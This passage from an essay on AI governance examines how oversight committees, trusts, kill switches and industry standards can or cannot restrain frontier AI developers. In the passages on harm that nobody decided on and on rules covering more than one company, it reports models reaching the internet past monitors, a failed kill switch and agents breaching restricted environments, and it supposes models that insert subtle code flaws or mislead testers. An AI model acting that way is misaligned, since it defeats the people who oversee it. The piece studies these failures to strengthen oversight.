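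OpenAI is the clearest case of an owner that bound itself to get permission. Two attorneys general could obstruct the restructuring it wanted, so it agreed to a settlement that included a committee with the power to halt its releases. By Kolter's account, the committee already had most of these powers, but OpenAI had granted them voluntarily in 2024 and could have withdrawn them. Now it would first have to deal with the attorneys general. In the terms above, the settlement raised *K* more than *C*.

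Anthropic's founders created their trust largely because they wanted one, so the investors needed more persuading than they did. When Anthropic gave the trust its special share, it also gave new investors a seat on the board, and the supermajority rule offered them a way to change the arrangement. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how worried investors and clients then asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Investors wanted to hear that no outside body would suddenly disrupt the company, which is close to the sceptic's point.

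Investors still funded Anthropic. TIME reported in 2024 that the company had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. Public investors bought shares in November 2026 despite a warning in the prospectus that the company's structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. This shows that investors will accept a trust with the right to choose directors while the company is growing fast, but not how they would react if the trust's directors kept a finished model off the market for a year.

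Little evidence supports the other half of the dilemma, that a weak committee will at least survive. Google's 2019 council had no binding powers and lasted nine days. Axon's board could only advise, and most of its members left when the company ignored them. Owners lose little by dropping a weak committee, so they may do so after the first serious embarrassment.

The powers an owner gives up depend on what the other side asks for. Investors tend to ask for a way to withdraw their money, and Meta could satisfy many of its critics with rulings on individual posts. An attorney general concerned mainly with charitable assets might accept a large donation and a weak committee. A public authority that wants a strong committee has to ask for one specifically, while the company still needs something from it. It also has to make sure that abolishing the committee later would have worse consequences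 for the company than a few bad headlines.

Phasing in the powers can make them easier to accept. Anthropic's trust was to gain its board majority over about four years, and the first directors to lose influence couldn't know which decisions would be at stake by then. An owner that would refuse to give a committee power over next month's launch may agree to give it power over launches starting in three years, particularly if the owner thinks its own models will be safe. But the handover needs a fixed date or a measurable trigger, such as a certain level of capability, because an owner that has to agree again when the time comes will know which launch it is putting at risk.

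## Where a committee's authority stops

A right to delay a launch matters only if the committee still exists when the launch comes up, learns about it in time and has the staff to examine it. The owner usually has some influence over all three conditions. Better contracts can reduce that influence, but they don't bind rival companies that haven't signed them.

### What the owner can undo

Google dissolved its 2019 council. A company attracts less attention if it keeps a committee but gives it too few staff for its work. Suppose a committee's staff of four reviews eight models a year, so each model gets half a year of one person's work. If the company cuts the staff to two and doubles the number of models, each model gets a quarter as much work, even though the committee keeps all its formal powers.

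A committee also relies on the company's own safety teams for much of its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An owner could promise to tell the committee before reorganising such a team, and to name who will take over each of the team's tasks.

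An owner can also bypass a committee by deciding which matters fall under its authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI leaders' decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from research to release, but says only that the committee "may" oversee the results. Someone inside the company presumably chooses which results it sees. A company could also keep a launch to a million people from the committee by calling it a "limited preview". The committee's charter should therefore define a release by how many outsiders can use the model and what the model can do on their machines.

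Finally, the owner can rewrite the policy that the committee applies. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

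Anthropic's reason is serious, since a pause prevents little harm if a rival soon runs the same risk. But the pledge would now lapse when a rival is close, which is when the company is most tempted to cut corners. The old policy required Anthropic's board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but not to get the trustees' consent. The trustees could therefore have objected to the change but not stopped it.

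Anthropic has since shown that it can wait without such a pledge. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company is using the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety work and more than 100 others will follow. This is a good use of the delay, but Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the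 risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic chose to do so in November, although its own policy no longer clearly required it.

A company may also have good reasons to change its policy quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August after GPT-6 Astra neared a critical cyber threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A sensible rule would let the owner tighten the policy at once but require the committee's consent to weaken it. Any weaker version would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. The owner could still correct a foolish rule, but couldn't remove one to clear the way for a launch the following month.

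### OpenAI's board in November 2023

People with no formal say over a decision can also reverse it. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold its products. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company, but no investor had a seat on the board. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four could dismiss the chief executive.

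On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company that day. In their announcement they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch.

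By Monday the board was losing control of the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they warned that they might follow unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. The signers said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a plan to let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return.

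Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, according to Stokel-Walker. The departing directors were Sutskever, McCauley and Toner. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

The board kept its legal right to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make 700 people work for the one it chose. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. An engineer who resigns alone loses a job and colleagues, but these engineers could have moved to Microsoft together. If they had gone, the directors would still have had full authority over the company, but too few people would have been left to do much of its work.

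Taylor and Summers then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. These findings deserve some weight, although Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

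Some people conclude that oversight failed. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and repeatedly given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. If that is right, the directors couldn't do their job while he stayed, and people with a financial interest in the company overruled them when they acted. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives.

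Others think the board used its power badly. The directors asked hundreds of employees to accept a drastic decision without telling them what Altman had done. They had no lasting successor ready, and they hadn't found out how Microsoft would respond. If the board had presented its evidence on the first day, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Nobody knows whether a better-prepared board would have won, and the financial pressure would have existed either way. The episode is weaker evidence against a right to delay a launch than against a right to dismiss a chief executive. Six more weeks of testing is a much smaller burden on employees than losing a leader they admire, and Kolter has testified that nobody pushed back when his committee used its authority. A committee that might someday have to take drastic action should prepare reasons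 it can publish, and should find out beforehand who could leave, withdraw money or cut off computing power.

### Harm that nobody decided on

A launch gives a committee something to vote on. Training and internal tests run day and night, and a system can do harm before anyone has proposed a decision, as happened with the break-in at Hugging Face. The committee can still agree in advance on limits that always apply and on events that stop work automatically. It could, for example, ask for these:

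| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| A model in training reaches the live internet | The run stops, and only someone outside the training team can restart it |
| The monitors stop working | The run pauses until they work again |
| Agents that should be isolated exchange messages | The test stops, and the committee gets a report within a day |
| A new frontier model finishes training | Nobody uses it to improve its successor until a waiting period ends |

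OpenAI has adopted something like the first of these and now trains frontier models without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

Such a mechanism can fail. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in September OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The dates suggest that this was the same incident. If so, OpenAI needed at least another hour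 and a half to stop the model after the investigation began. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

A committee should therefore ask to see the results of regular drills as well as the rule for stopping a training run. Engineers could trigger the stop on a real run each month and record how long the model takes to halt. False alarms are also a problem. If a company starts 1,000 runs a week and a trigger wrongly stops 1% of them, staff have to deal with ten needless interruptions a week and will soon look for a way to switch the trigger off. The committee would do better to choose as triggers a few events that rarely happen by accident.

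A waiting period gives the committee time to meet before a model is used to help develop the next one. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is enough to read the main test results and hold one meeting, but hardly enough to commission new tests and discuss the results.

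Faster development also means more progress between reviews held at fixed intervals. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a committee that meets every three months faces roughly as much change between meetings as it used to face in six months. It may be better to hold some reviews when models reach certain capabilities, so that reviews happen sooner when progress is faster.

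Standing limits can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. A ban on internet access doesn't stop a model from slipping a subtle flaw into code its engineers will later use. The committee could require a second team to review such code, but only after someone had recognised the risk. It could also let any engineer stop a run over a concern the limits don't cover, and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

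### Rivals and the price of a delay

A committee at one company has no authority over the others. WPXI reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year.

A simple calculation shows why a small lead makes delays expensive. Suppose a rival is somewhere between 0 and *m* months behind, with every gap equally likely. A delay of *t* months then lets the rival catch up with probability *t*/*m*, as long as *t* is no greater than *m*. If the delay costs *c* a month in lost sales, and losing the lead costs *V*, the owner's expected cost is

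*ct* + *Vt*/*m*.

Let *c* be 5 and *V* be 100, and suppose the committee asks for a delay of six weeks, or 1.5 months. If the rival may be up to six months behind, the owner loses 7.5 + 25 = 32.5 by waiting. If the rival is at most three months behind, the owner loses 7.5 + 50 = 57.5. An owner that would lose 40 by defying its committee accepts the delay in the first case and refuses it in the second. If the rival had to wait just as long, the owner would lose only 7.5 and would accept the delay in either case.

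OpenAI's leaders describe a similar experience. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said its training pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic's shares, however, rose 15.9% on the day it announced its own delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic published other news that day, but the rise suggests that investors don't regard every delay as a disaster.

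Some rivals might prefer to pause if they could trust one another. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The model has four outcomes, depending on the size of the lead, the prize for winning, how certain that prize is, and how bad losing control would be. Both sides may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to think a catastrophe would be worse, but not if it has fewer chips.

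This suggests that a committee could influence a rival it can't command by publishing convincing evidence of a danger. The owner may object that the same evidence would help the rival build a better model, but the committee could often describe the failure without explaining how its company achieved the capability behind it. Some rivals would still dismiss any warning from a competitor.

Rivals also need a way to check that the others have stopped. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect. The New Indian Express argues that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside a company could tell the difference, but a foreign government would have to let them in.

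A committee can insist on strong security before a training run begins, but it has no power over a thief who takes the weights or over everyone who downloads a model the company has published. Competitors can also gain some of a model's abilities without copying its weights by training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Amodei wants stronger measures against distillation and tighter controls on chip exports to China.

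Governments can ignore a company's committee, and some see a slowdown as a threat. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. A government that thinks this way may press a company to move faster than its committee advises, or build the system itself.

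Even without rivals, a system able to mislead its testers would also mislead a committee that relies on their results.

### Rules that cover more than one company

If every competitor had to meet the same standard, a cautious company would lose less by waiting. The main proposals differ widely in whom they cover and what happens to a company that disobeys.

| Arrangement | Who must comply | Penalty | Start |
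|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Its members, not yet decided | Not announced | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | None in law | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Australia's planned law | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | "Significant penalties" | No date yet |
| Amodei's proposed US law | American frontier developers | The government could block training or use | Needs an act of Congress |

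#### The companies' standards body

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December the companies had apparently not launched it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, establish qualifications for auditors and define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. The people planning it disagree about whether it should also test models itself.

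Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a law behind it, the new body could expel a member for breaking its rules, but the member might continue operating as before.

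Its membership may also leave out important developers. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round of assessments probably won't include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. In the earlier calculation, a standard for three companies reduces what the owner loses by delaying only to the extent that those three are the rivals the owner fears.

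The same article lists Paul Christiano among the possible scientific advisers. He knows the subject well, but he also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he might have to help set standards for a company the foundation controls. The standards body would face the same shortage of independent experts as a committee at one company, and an error in its standards would affect every member.

Critics worry more about what the members would do together. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that an agreement to slow down would protect established companies from new ones. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that asked for exemptions from that law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race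 when Amodei called for a slower one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, anticipates such suspicions and replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this drew accusations of regulatory capture.

The danger of a cartel depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Three rivals that coordinate their next launch dates can keep prices high and give customers fewer choices. An agreement to run the same safety tests or report the same kinds of incident restricts competition much less. A government could approve agreements on testing and reporting while still prohibiting those on launch dates. It could also give smaller developers a say in standards they may later have to meet.

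A common standard also requires companies to measure capability the same way. OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes set levels of capability. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. If companies can calculate perplexity differently, each has a reason to choose the method that puts its next model below the capability limit.

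#### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If all six companies comply, each will have a committee of directors with some responsibility for AI safety. These directors would still run the business, so they wouldn't be the outsiders that an advisory oversight committee requires. The auditor could give them independent evidence, though much would depend on who chose the auditor and what it was allowed to see.

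The accord is voluntary, and no court can order a company to keep to it. The FTC can still act against a company that deceives its customers, and a false public claim to have met the accord's terms might count as deception. But a company could avoid that risk by announcing that it was leaving. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned, according to InfoCom, that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

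The accord's requirements may also be easier to meet than the companies' other promises. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi finds it plausible that OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors satisfy the accord, even though they fall short of Altman's pledge.

#### Audits and the law

A law can give companies a reason to accept audits without forcing them to. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that its model caused. Certification would have been voluntary, and the main penalty for refusing it would have been going without that defence. Such a scheme could persuade many companies to accept outside inspection, but it would also weaken the fear of lawsuits that can make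 an owner listen to a committee. Certifiers would also have a reason to be lenient if they competed for developers' fees.

Under Amodei's proposal, companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new safety rules. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the most advanced models, and companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety. The proposal would cover much of what a committee at one company can't, including that company's American rivals. Congress would have to pass it, and Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

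Australia plans to require security controls throughout development, independent evaluation and rapid reports of incidents to the government. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce these duties against every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, but the government hasn't yet published a draft law or defined which models it would cover. The duties would depend on where a company operates, so they could apply to both American and Chinese developers. But a developer that cared more about building a powerful system than about selling it in Australia could avoid them by staying out of the market.
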